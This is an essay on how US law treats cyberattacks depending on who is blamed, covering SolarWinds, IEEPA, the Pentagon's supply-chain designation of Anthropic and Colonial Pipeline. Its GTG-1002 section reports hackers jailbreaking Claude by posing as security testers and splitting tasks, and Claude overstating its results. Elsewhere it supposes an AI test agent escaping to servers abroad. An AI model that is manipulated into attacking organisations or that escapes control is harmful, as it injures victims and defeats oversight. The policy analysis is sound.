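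Imagine a hospital group that loses $100 million in an attack and has $80 million of insurance. If a gang did it, the group bears $20 million. If the US government blames a foreign state and the attack was severe enough for the exclusion, the group may have to bear all $100 million. Officials might make the accusation for diplomatic reasons, with only moderate confidence, and it could still deprive the group of its $80 million payout. A company that expects this has a reason to lobby against a public accusation, and its insurer has a reason to want one.

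### If a foreign army ran the agents

Suppose the president determined that China's army was using AI agents in a campaign against American power companies. Under section 1642 or the 2022 provision, he could authorize Cyber Command to break into the servers abroad that controlled the agents, delete the agents' software and lock out the operators. Neither provision requires that a human carried out the attack directly. Delegated approval under NSPM-13 might be especially useful, because agents could move to new servers faster than the White House could consider each server.

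International law would still limit the operation. Ney notes that a countermeasure is a response to a wrongful act attributed to a state. China might be responsible for the attack, but the server could be in Germany, whose government had done nothing wrong and might object to American soldiers breaking into it. Even after correctly identifying the attacker, a president would need a legal basis for entering a third country's network, such as that country's consent.

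Within the United States, the most important phrase is "foreign cyberspace." If the agents ran on rented computers in Virginia, or sent their requests to a model hosted by a Californian company, neither provision would authorize Cyber Command to act against those systems, but the FBI could seek a warrant. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says that military cyber forces may respond to a major attack on US critical infrastructure only if ordered to. Ney describes most of the Pentagon's work defending elections as sharing information and supporting civilian agencies.

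Section 1642 lets the defense secretary make voluntary arrangements with private companies to share information about attackers. It doesn't let him order an AI company to hand over transcripts, close an account, shut down a model or surrender its weights. Other laws restrict the use of the armed forces for domestic policing. A foreign threat also doesn't give the president general power over American businesses. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to keep a strike from interrupting weapons production.

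These limits may matter less than they seem to. If an AI company were told that the Chinese army was using its model, it would probably cooperate without an order. The Pentagon can also put conditions in its contracts with companies that sell to it. But a company could still refuse or insist on a warrant, and section 1642 would give Cyber Command no way to overrule it.

The law is less clear if no state is behind the agents. If an American company's agent escaped during a test and kept running on a server overseas, the provisions that require a finding against a foreign government or power wouldn't apply. Cyber Command could cite the broader wording of the law that section 1632 amended, which covers operations to defend the country and gives an attack by a foreign power as one example. The president could also claim constitutional authority. Both arguments are plausible, but neither has the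 clear backing from Congress that a finding against China would provide.

This difference gives officials who want to use the military a reason to prefer a foreign culprit. If the escaped agent ran on a DeepSeek model, they might be tempted to treat the model's Chinese origin as evidence of a Chinese operation. They could reach that conclusion in secret, and members of Congress who had received a classified briefing would be best placed to challenge it.

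## Blaming a foreign intelligence service after SolarWinds

The US government also blamed Russia for the SolarWinds hack of 2020, but this time it accused a spy agency of stealing information. The new powers went mostly to civilian agencies instead of the military. CISA gained the right to search other agencies' networks for intruders, and President Biden ordered the creation of a board to investigate serious breaches. By the end of January 2025 the board had no members, and CISA lost about a third of its staff that year.

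### A back door in a routine update

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program for managing computer networks. According to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a review by Congress's auditors, hackers had entered the company's network by January 2019. They first added test code to Orion, then in February 2020 hid a back door in a file that SolarWinds included in its updates. Customers could download the infected updates from late March to early June. The updates carried the company's genuine digital signature, so they looked authentic.

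The back door did nothing for about two weeks after a customer installed it. It then contacted the hackers, who decided which victims to pursue. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received an infected update but that the hackers went on to compromise fewer than 100. Nine federal agencies were among the victims.

The first evidence came from a private security firm, FireEye, which was itself a victim. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) describes how well the hackers hid. They disguised the back door's messages as Orion's normal traffic, used servers in the victim's country and gave them names copied from the victim's machines. One of their tools shared no code with any malware seen before, so investigators had no code match like the one that had pointed to North Korea after WannaCry.

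FireEye tracked the hackers under a neutral label, UNC2452, without naming a country. In May 2022, it merged that label with APT29, a group tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. By then the US government had been blaming the SVR for more than a year.

### Why spying limits the response

Some senators described the hack as an act of war, with Dick Durbin calling it "virtually a declaration of war". The law professor Michael Schmitt disagreed in Just Security's *Russia’s SolarWinds Operation and International Law*. A state breaks international law only if an act is attributable to it and violates an obligation it owes to another state. No general rule forbids spying, so Schmitt looked for another rule the hack might have broken.

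| Rule | What would break it | How it applied to SolarWinds |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the use of force | Significant physical damage or injury, and perhaps a lasting loss of function | The hack caused none of these |
| Ban on intervention | Coercing a state over a choice that belongs to it | Collecting information doesn't force a choice |
| Sovereignty, if it is a separate rule | Damage on the state's territory, or interference with government functions | The best argument is that victims had to replace equipment, which Schmitt considered a stretch |

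These answers restrict what the victim may do. Self-defense requires an armed attack, and a countermeasure requires the other state to have broken the law first. The victim can still use retorsion, meaning unfriendly but legal acts such as sanctions and the expulsion of diplomats. Chatham House's *The SolarWinds hack* reached a similar conclusion from the Pentagon's legal position that espionage alone does not break international law.

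Other lawyers think the hack was probably illegal. *Illegal* (Coco, Dias and van Benthem, 2022) accepts that spying isn't banned but points out that spies must still follow other rules. It argues that the hackers harmed far more people than they wanted to spy on, and damaged public trust in software updates, which everybody needs for security. It also acknowledges that the rules it relies on are disputed. *Not Illegal* (Eichensehr, 2022) disagrees, and notes that the United States itself never called the hack illegal under international law.

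Washington had a practical reason for this restraint, since a rule that condemned the SVR could also condemn the NSA. The law professor Jack Goldsmith, quoted by Schmitt, observed that the US government hacks foreign government networks on a huge scale every day. *SolarWinds* (Eichensehr 2021) describes how Anne Neuberger, a White House cyber official, tried to avoid this problem by stressing scale. She said in February 2021 that such a broad compromise was more than a single incident of espionage because it could become disruptive. *SolarWinds as a Constitutive Moment*, published by Just Security, quotes a related objection that Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA, had made to the "indiscriminate nature" of a hack that exposed thousands of companies.

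Calling the hack espionage also made a military response harder to justify under US law. Section 1642 lets Cyber Command respond to a Russian "campaign of attacks", but Congress didn't say whether stealing documents is an attack, so a president could have argued that it was.

### Trump, China and the joint statement

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo was the first member of the Trump administration to blame Russia publicly. He said in a radio interview on December 18, 2020, that it was "pretty clearly" the Russians (Fortune, *Mike Pompeo*, 2020). The next day President Trump tweeted, without offering evidence, that the media was exaggerating the hack and that China might be responsible.

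White House officials had reportedly prepared their own statement calling Russia "the main actor" but were ordered at the last minute not to release it. SecurityWeek attributes this account to one anonymous official, so it isn't certain. Officials had reason to be careful about contradicting the president. Axios' *Blame game begins over massive SolarWinds hack* (2020) notes that he had fired Krebs a month earlier for affirming that the 2020 election was secure.

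On January 5, 2021, the FBI, CISA, ODNI and the NSA said that the hackers were "likely Russian in origin" and seemed to be gathering intelligence. CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2021) opens by describing the agencies' work as done "on behalf of President Trump", though the statement contradicted his tweet. *Hack of federal agencies 'likely Russian in origin,' say security agencies* (Tucker and Bajak, 2021) reported that it was unclear why the agencies spoke when they did, but that members of Congress who had been briefed were demanding a public answer. Senator Mark Warner complained that day that even this "tentative attribution" had taken more than three weeks (Warner, 2021).

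The next administration, under Biden, made a firmer finding on April 15. It named the SVR, and the intelligence agencies expressed high confidence in that attribution. The White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) lists the response, which included a new sanctions order, measures against six Russian technology companies and the expulsion of ten diplomatic personnel. Some of these measures also responded to election interference and other Russian conduct. Russia denied hacking anyone. The Record's *White House formally blames Russian intelligence service SVR for SolarWinds hack* reports that Britain backed the finding, while the European Commission blamed Russia without naming the SVR.

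All the publicly announced measures were retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that parts of the response would be unseen, so the public list may leave out a covert operation.

### What civilian agencies gained

CISA's most important new power came from the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, which became law on January 1, 2021. Section 1705 lets the agency hunt on civilian agencies' networks for intruders who have already got past the defenses, even if those agencies haven't agreed or been told in advance. Previously, CISA had generally needed permission. The act also let CISA subpoena internet providers to identify the owner of a vulnerable system, and it created the Office of the National Cyber Director.

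Both chambers had passed the bill by December 11, two days before the public learned of the SolarWinds hack, so it was not Congress's response to the hack. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission had proposed the hunting power and the new office in March 2020. Congress had created that commission in 2018, in the same act that contained section 1642.

The SolarWinds hack could still have helped the bill at the last stage, because Trump vetoed it on December 23 and Congress had to override him. But his objections concerned other matters, including legal protections for social media companies. The bill had also first passed by more than the two-thirds needed for an override, 335 to 78 in the House and 84 to 13 in the Senate. The hack probably led to more use of the new power, but it probably wasn't why Congress created it.

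CISA's extra funding is more plausibly a result of the hack. In January 2021 Biden asked for $690 million for CISA as part of his pandemic relief plan, citing recent breaches of federal systems. Congress gave it $650 million in March, a large one-time addition to an annual budget of about $2 billion. Congress approved the money before the government formally blamed the SVR, when the official position was still "likely Russian".

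Executive Order 14028, which Biden signed on May 12, 2021, is the clearest case. GAO describes the order as prompted in part by SolarWinds. Several of its requirements match problems that the investigation had exposed:

- Agencies had kept uneven records, which limited the evidence, so the order called for common rules on logging.
- Sharing information had been slow, so the order told officials to remove contract terms that kept technology suppliers from reporting threats.
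- The hackers had entered through a supplier, so the order called for security standards for software sold to the government.

The order also required civilian agencies to give CISA more data from their computers, and required CISA to report on how it was using its new hunting power. CISA can do little with a legal right to search a network if nobody has installed the tools or saved the logs, so the order may have helped it as much as the statute did.

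None of these measures depended on Russia being guilty. For comparison, in March 2021, while the SolarWinds response continued, Microsoft disclosed that hackers were exploiting flaws in its Exchange email software. The government formed a second coordination group with the same members as the first: the FBI, CISA and ODNI, supported by the NSA. The White House's *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021) announced in April that both groups were standing down because patching had increased and the number of victims was falling.

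The US government did not publicly blame hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security for the Exchange campaign until July, after the coordination group had finished its work. If China had been behind SolarWinds, as Trump suggested, the sanctions and expulsions would have changed, but CISA would probably have received the same money and powers. Executive Order 14028 came five days after a criminal gang's attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down its fuel line, which suggests that the identity of the attackers mattered less than the repeated failures.

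The NSA might have gained more power. The hackers had used servers inside the United States, where the agency's power to monitor networks is limited. General Nakasone, who led both the NSA and Cyber Command, told senators in March 2021 that foreign hackers were taking advantage of this blind spot. Blaming a foreign spy agency would have supported a request for domestic monitoring powers, but the administration said it wasn't seeking them and put more effort into cooperating with private companies. Civil liberties concerns were an obvious obstacle, and the existing proposals for CISA were easier to carry out.

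### The board that never studied SolarWinds

Executive Order 14028 also called for a Cyber Safety Review Board, loosely modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board. Its members came from government and industry. The order required the board to start by reviewing SolarWinds, the incident that had led to the December 2020 coordination group.

When the board started work in 2022, it studied a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, instead of SolarWinds. Officials said others had already studied SolarWinds closely. GAO records a 60-day review by the National Security Council, but the president's own staff conducted it internally, and it was no substitute for a public report.

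The omission may have hidden a second supplier's mistakes. ProPublica reported in 2024 that a Microsoft employee had spent years warning the company about a weakness that the SolarWinds hackers later used to reach victims' cloud accounts. A public review in 2022 might have revealed this earlier. The board later showed that it was willing to criticize Microsoft. In a 2024 report on a different hack, which it attributed to a group affiliated with China, it found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and had an inadequate security culture.

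In January 2025, at the start of Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese spying campaign against American phone companies. Biden officials had asked Congress to establish the board by statute and give it subpoena power, but Congress hadn't done so, which meant a new administration could end the board's work with a memo.

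CISA's power to hunt for threats is safer because it is in a statute, but the agency now has fewer people to use it. Its staff fell from about 3,400 to about 2,400 during 2025, and the White House proposed cutting its budget by nearly $500 million for fiscal 2026. Many Republicans resented CISA's past work on elections and disinformation, so the cuts weren't a judgment that the response to SolarWinds had failed. Some of the executive order's effects have faded too. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement that software suppliers certify their security practices in a standard form.

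### Treating the victim as a negligent supplier

Blaming the SVR didn't protect SolarWinds from its own regulators. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown. The SEC alleged that they had overstated the company's security and understated known risks, before the attack and when they disclosed it. The complaint covered far more than the leaked password that executives had blamed on an intern.

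In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. He found that the claims about what the company said after the attack relied on hindsight and speculation. He let the SEC pursue a fraud claim over a security statement on the company's website that described strong password and access controls. At that stage he had to assume that the SEC's allegations were true, so his ruling didn't establish that the statement was false.

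Engelmayer also rejected the SEC's attempt to extend its authority. Public companies must keep "internal accounting controls", and the SEC argued that these included controls on who could get into a company's computers. He held that the phrase referred to financial accounting. If he had agreed with the SEC, it could have used an accounting law to judge the cybersecurity of almost every public company in the country.

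In October 2024 four of SolarWinds' customers, Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast, agreed to pay the SEC nearly $7 million in total over claims that they had played down how the hack affected them. They neither admitted nor denied the findings. In November 2025, under new leadership, the SEC dropped what remained of its case against SolarWinds and Brown, on terms that prevent it from bringing the same claims again. It said the decision didn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

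No court decided whether SolarWinds had misled its investors. The intelligence agencies' case against Russia required evidence of who had entered the network, whereas the SEC needed evidence of what the company had written about its security and what its employees knew when they wrote it.

### GTG-1002, a finding by an AI company

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying campaign in which hackers used its Claude model. Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which it called GTG-1002. The hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

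According to Anthropic, the hackers persuaded Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing and broke the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. It did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each intrusion. Claude exaggerated its successes and sometimes invented passwords, so the hackers had to check its results.

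*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) excludes SolarWinds from its study of autonomous weapons because the forensic evidence points to a human operator behind the hackers' actions. The GTG-1002 campaign comes closer to qualifying. Claude chose many of the individual steps, but people picked the targets and approved the major steps. If Anthropic's account is right, GTG-1002 was espionage with far less human labor, and the legal arguments about SolarWinds would apply to it with little change.

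The evidence for the Chinese connection is much harder to assess. Anthropic published a 13-page report that described the stages of the attack but didn't name the victims or explain why it blamed China. It also left out the technical traces, such as internet addresses and file signatures, that security firms usually publish so that others can look for the same intruders. The researcher Kevin Beaumont criticized this omission. Other specialists doubted that Claude had worked as independently as the company claimed, because they had struggled to get such good results from similar models. Anthropic also had to correct a statement about how fast the model had sent requests.

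Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious research to win regulation that would hurt its open-source competitors. That motive is possible, but it isn't evidence that the report was false. Anthropic was also admitting that hackers had fooled its own product into attacking real organizations, which it would be unlikely to invent. It had reasonable grounds for withholding some details, which could have exposed victims or taught hackers how they had been caught, but outsiders still had to take the attribution on trust. China's embassy in Washington denied involvement.

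"High confidence" meant something different in the Claude case than it did in April 2021. The finding against the SVR came from intelligence agencies that could compare evidence from many victims with intercepted communications, and Britain endorsed it. In the Claude case, one company made the judgment, mostly from records of its own accounts, and no US agency appears to have publicly endorsed it in the weeks that followed. No sanctions or expulsions were announced.

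Congress reacted first, when the House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing dangerous capabilities, appeared at a hearing on December 17, 2025. Anthropic said it had notified victims and worked with the authorities during its investigation, so the FBI or the intelligence agencies may have acted privately. But no institution is known to have received new legal authority because of GTG-1002. Anthropic itself closed the accounts and decided when to tell the public and how much evidence to show, whereas the government made most of those decisions after SolarWinds.

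## When a foreign threat unlocks emergency powers

The sanctions that followed NotPetya and SolarWinds relied largely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president control transactions after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. If the president blames a foreign government for an AI-run attack, the Treasury can freeze the money of that government's front companies the same day, without asking a judge. If the attacker was an American acting alone, the act is almost useless. Other laws have looser conditions, and in 2026 the Pentagon used one of them against Anthropic, an American company, after a dispute over contract terms.

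### The conditions in IEEPA

A president has to satisfy four conditions:

1. *A declared emergency.* The president must declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976.
2. *An unusual threat.* The threat must be "unusual and extraordinary" and endanger national security, foreign policy or the economy.
3. *A foreign source.* The U.S. Code's *50 USC 1701* requires the threat to have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States".
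4. *A foreign interest.* The president may control only property and transactions in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest.

The first two conditions rarely stop a president, because courts usually accept the White House's judgment that a threat is unusual. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) notes that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis, more than four decades ago.

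The third condition depends directly on attribution. Congress didn't define "substantial part", so a president has some room to argue that a threat is foreign when an American rents servers abroad or works with foreign partners. The fourth condition is broad too, since an indirect foreign interest in property can be enough. In 2003 the federal appeals court in Washington let the Treasury keep a Texas charity's assets frozen because Hamas, the Palestinian group, had an interest in them. An American organization can therefore lose control of its money if officials tie it to a foreign culprit.

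A president who meets the conditions can block, regulate or prohibit the transactions and make people hand over records of them. After an AI attack, the power to demand records could be as useful as the power over the transactions themselves. The president might be able to get an AI company's records about a foreign customer, though the Stored Communications Act could still protect the customer's prompts.

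### Exempt information and the president's veto

Congress has largely exempted information from IEEPA. A 1988 amendment stopped presidents from using the act to restrict trade in books, films and other "informational materials", and a 1994 amendment extended the exemption to materials in any format. In 2020 Trump tried to use IEEPA against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Two federal judges blocked the restrictions, partly because TikTok's users were exchanging informational materials. Congress had to pass a separate law in 2024 to force a sale.

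The exception would matter if officials wanted to stop Americans from downloading a Chinese model after an attack. A user could argue that DeepSeek's published weights are information, like an encyclopedia, and the government would probably answer that they are working software. No court appears to have ruled on the question. Selling access to a hosted model looks more like an ordinary service, but a company that does so could cite the TikTok rulings to argue that the exception applies to it too.

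An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which takes only a notice. Congress can end one sooner, but this has become much harder since 1976, when the two chambers could do it without the president's approval. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in another case that Congress can't undo executive action without giving the president a chance to veto the decision. Congress then rewrote the law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

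In 2019 both chambers of Congress voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared at the southern border under other statutes. He vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the two-thirds it needed.

### IEEPA in cyber and technology policy

Four executive orders show how presidents have applied the act to computers. Each depends on a different finding.

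| Order | President and date | What it lets officials do | What they must find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13694 | Obama, April 2015 | Freeze the assets of hackers and their supporters | Who carried out or supported an attack from abroad |
| 13873 | Trump, May 2019 | Ban risky technology deals | That a "foreign adversary" controls the supplier or has jurisdiction over it |
| 13984 | Trump, January 2021 | Require cloud companies to check foreign customers' identities | That the customer is foreign |
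| 14024 | Biden, April 2021 | Freeze assets over harmful Russian activities | A link to the Russian government or to listed parts of the economy |

Only the first order is mainly about attributing attacks. Obama's version let the Treasury sanction "any person" responsible, including an American, if the hacking came largely from abroad. In June 2025 Trump narrowed the main provisions to foreign persons, which the White House said would prevent misuse against domestic political opponents. A 2024 law on cyber sanctions, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, has the same limit.

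Order 13873 doesn't require an attack. The Commerce Department used it in June 2024 to stop Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States, because the company is subject to Russian jurisdiction. The department could probably use the order against a Chinese AI service without showing that the service had harmed anyone.

Order 13984 dealt with a problem that also slowed the Hugging Face investigation: attackers rent computers from companies that may not know who they are. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules that would require cloud companies to check customers' identities and report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with hacking. The rules weren't final when Biden left office a year later.

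The US government has also used IEEPA in other cases involving AI. In August 2023 Biden declared an emergency over American investment in sensitive Chinese technology. The resulting rules, which took effect in January 2025, ban some investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems, including any system trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. In December 2024, in an otherwise ordinary sanctions case, the Treasury sanctioned a Moscow organization that it accused of using generative AI to produce election disinformation for the GRU.

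### What the tariff ruling changed

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act doesn't authorize tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China and over trade deficits, and had taxed imports from nearly every country. The act lists nine things a president may do to foreign transactions, such as "regulate" or "prohibit" them. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that none of the nine includes the power to raise revenue, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

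The Court did not decide whether trade deficits are an unusual and extraordinary threat. Its ruling limits what a president can do after declaring an emergency, but declaring one remains about as easy as before. The dissent, quoted in The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda*, pointed out that nobody in the case disputed the president's power to impose quotas or total embargoes. Sanctions on foreign hackers look safer still, since presidents have normally used IEEPA to freeze foreign assets.

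A more ambitious use of these powers would face legal obstacles. Suppose a president declared an emergency over Chinese AI and then required every American developer to get a license before training a large model. Most of the computers, staff and customers affected would be American, even though the threat was foreign. The government would have to find a foreign interest in each developer's property, perhaps through a foreign shareholder.

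Roberts, joined by two other justices, wrote that a president needs clear permission from Congress for powers this far-reaching, even in an emergency. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to decide the tariff case. No majority backed the broader principle, but a licensing rule based on IEEPA would probably lose under either approach.

The government might take a while to lose a court challenge to an emergency order. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that lower courts put their own rulings against the tariffs on hold, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court decided. By then the first tariffs were about a year old. An AI company that received a doubtful emergency order might have to obey it for just as long.

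### One attack blamed three ways

In the earlier example of the power company whose 300,000 customers lost electricity, suppose that the agents ran on rented servers in Virginia and used a model hosted by a company in California. Whoever was responsible paid for both from a bank account in New York that still holds $2 million. The cases below share the same evidence about the agents' actions and differ only in who is found to be behind them.

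| Condition | A Chinese spy agency | A US citizen acting alone | A US company's test agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared emergency | Yes, the one from 2015, which presidents have kept renewing | No, the 2015 emergency concerns hacking from abroad | No, for the same reason |
| Unusual threat | Yes | Arguable | Arguable |
| Foreign source | Yes | No | No |
| Foreign interest | Yes, in the account and the rentals | No | None that matters, unless a foreign investor counts |
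| What the president could control | The $2 million, the server rental and the model account | Nothing | Nothing |

If the president blamed the Chinese agency, the Treasury could freeze the $2 million and forbid the companies in Virginia and California from serving the agency or its front companies. It could do this without the companies' consent and inside the United States, where section 1642 gives Cyber Command no power to act. The order would cut the agents off from their computers and their model, but it wouldn't delete any copies they had made elsewhere.

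If investigators blamed the citizen, the FBI could still seize the servers and the money, but only with a judge's approval. IEEPA wouldn't apply even if he were a Chinese citizen living in Texas with no help from abroad. A foreign national would then have an interest in the account, but the threat would still come from Texas.

The company's test agents are the hardest case for a president who wants to act quickly. If they had copied themselves to a server in Germany, a government lawyer could claim that the threat was partly foreign, but the claim would be weak if an American company had started the agents and the victim was an American power company. If a Gulf investment fund owned 5% of the developer, a president might claim a foreign interest in the fund's shares, but freezing the shares wouldn't stop the agents.

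### Laws with different triggers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept contracts needed for the national defense and fill them ahead of other orders, even without a foreign culprit or a declared emergency. "National defense" includes protecting critical infrastructure, so a president could use the act after any of the three findings to get replacement transformers for the power company.

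Officials can also use the act to demand information from industry. Biden's October 2023 executive order used it to make developers report on the training and safety tests of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president could try to demand similar reports after a domestic AI incident. But Congress designed the act to get things made and delivered, so it's a poor basis for ordering a company to switch something off.

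Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close or take over radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency. But to close wire facilities, the president must proclaim a war or a threat of war involving the United States. A foreign army's attack might support that proclamation, but a botched test couldn't.

Section 706 dates from the age of the telegraph, and it isn't clear that a data center counts as a wire facility under it. Sponsors of a Senate cybersecurity bill argued in 2010 that the section already gave presidents sweeping power over networks, which their bill would have narrowed. No president has used it to shut down the internet. The section's power over radio might reach mobile networks after a purely domestic attack, but turning off people's phones would make little sense as a way to stop agents in a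 data center.

Two procurement laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier that poses a "supply chain risk". Section 3252 of Title 10, from 2010, covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Section 4713 of Title 41, from 2018, covers similar acts by "any person", a difference that decided much of the dispute over Anthropic.

### Anthropic and the missing foreign link

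The Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That fall it demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions, but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline of February 27, 2026. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, and therefore a danger to national security, or he might instead treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

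Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designations, one under each procurement law, followed on March 3. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* notes that the label has traditionally been associated with foreign adversaries.

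The dispute tested whether officials could use powers associated with hostile foreigners against Anthropic, an American company they were angry with. It was not about attribution, since nobody was blaming Anthropic for an attack.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that they could not do so under section 3252. She held that the section is aimed at covert sabotage, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by being stubborn about a contract. The Pentagon had no evidence that Anthropic could alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The official who had been negotiating with the company wrote the Pentagon's four-page justification, which was ready one business day after Hegseth's announcement. Lin also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process.

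Lin did not hold that an adversary must be foreign. A 2012 Pentagon instruction she cited lists "other hostile elements" alongside foreign intelligence services and terrorists. An American supplier that secretly planted a back door might well qualify.

The federal appeals court in Washington, however, upheld the other designation on September 25. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that section 4713 covers the risk that any person may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The court held, 2–1, that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, even without a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower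 law, but it rejected the company's free speech and due process claims in its own case.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law doesn't reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her reading has the advantage of keeping some limits on the statute. Nearly every software company designs its products to refuse some tasks, and the majority's reading might let the Pentagon exclude many of these companies. But the majority's reading is closer to the statute's words, "any person". Congress could easily have written "an adversary" instead, as it had in 2010.

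Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic complains that the majority turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that can apply to every contractor. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would grant it because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work, but the appeals court's ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest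 of the government.

A foreign threat did help the Pentagon indirectly. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed Anthropic's financial losses against the danger of interfering with military technology during "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The United States was then at war with Iran, which made judges more reluctant to help Anthropic even though the company had no part in starting the war.

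### Does the law reward a foreign finding?

A president who blames a foreign government can freeze money, cut off accounts and demand records within hours, and may be able to send in Cyber Command. If he blames an American, he needs warrants and lawsuits. The laws on military hacking already tempt officials to favor a foreign culprit when the evidence is ambiguous, and this difference arguably adds to the temptation. Even honest officials may investigate the foreign lead first and stop when it seems good enough.

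One counterargument is that presidents usually find another legal authority when they want one. Biden had no foreign culprit when he used the Defense Production Act to get reports from AI developers, nor did Hegseth when he excluded Anthropic. Trump announced a new global tariff under a 1974 trade law on the day the Supreme Court struck down the IEEPA tariffs.

Officials can even influence companies without legal authority. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, but several law firms still told clients they might want to reconsider their relationship with the company. As Lin pointed out, the Pentagon could have enforced the ban quietly by denying new contracts to firms that ignored it.

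The reply is persuasive about companies that sell to the government, but much less so about everyone else. Section 4713 let the Pentagon stop buying Claude, but it didn't let anyone freeze Anthropic's bank accounts or stop its private customers from using its products. The other substitutes were also weaker than the powers they replaced. Biden's order got reports but couldn't stop a model from running, and the 1974 law limits tariffs to 15% and, unless Congress extends them, to 150 days.

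A finding that the threat is foreign is therefore most useful when officials want to control private money, servers or accounts before a judge can rule. Congress could reduce the temptation to call a threat foreign by creating a narrow power that applies whoever is responsible. For example, a judge could be available at any hour to approve an order cutting off an attacking agent's servers and model account for 72 hours. That would be slower than an IEEPA freeze and would do little about servers abroad, but officials could stop the agents before they knew whether a Chinese agency or a careless company in California was responsible.

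## Blaming criminals after the Colonial Pipeline attack

In May 2021, the US government blamed the shutdown of a major fuel pipeline on criminals and said Russia's government had not been involved. Prosecutors recovered much of the ransom within a month. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for screening airline passengers, made the most lasting gain in power when it began giving binding cybersecurity orders to pipeline companies.

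### The shutdown and the gang

Colonial Pipeline's 5,500 miles of pipe carry an estimated 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast, according to CyberScoop's *DOJ seizes $2.3 million in cryptocurrency payments from Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack* (2021). On May 7, an employee found a ransom note on a company computer. The ransomware had locked office systems, not the equipment that moves fuel, but managers stopped the pipeline in case the infection spread. It stayed closed for about a week, and many filling stations ran dry. The chief executive, Joseph Blount, later told senators that the intruders had used an old remote-access account protected only by a password. The company paid about 75 bitcoins, then worth $4.4 million.

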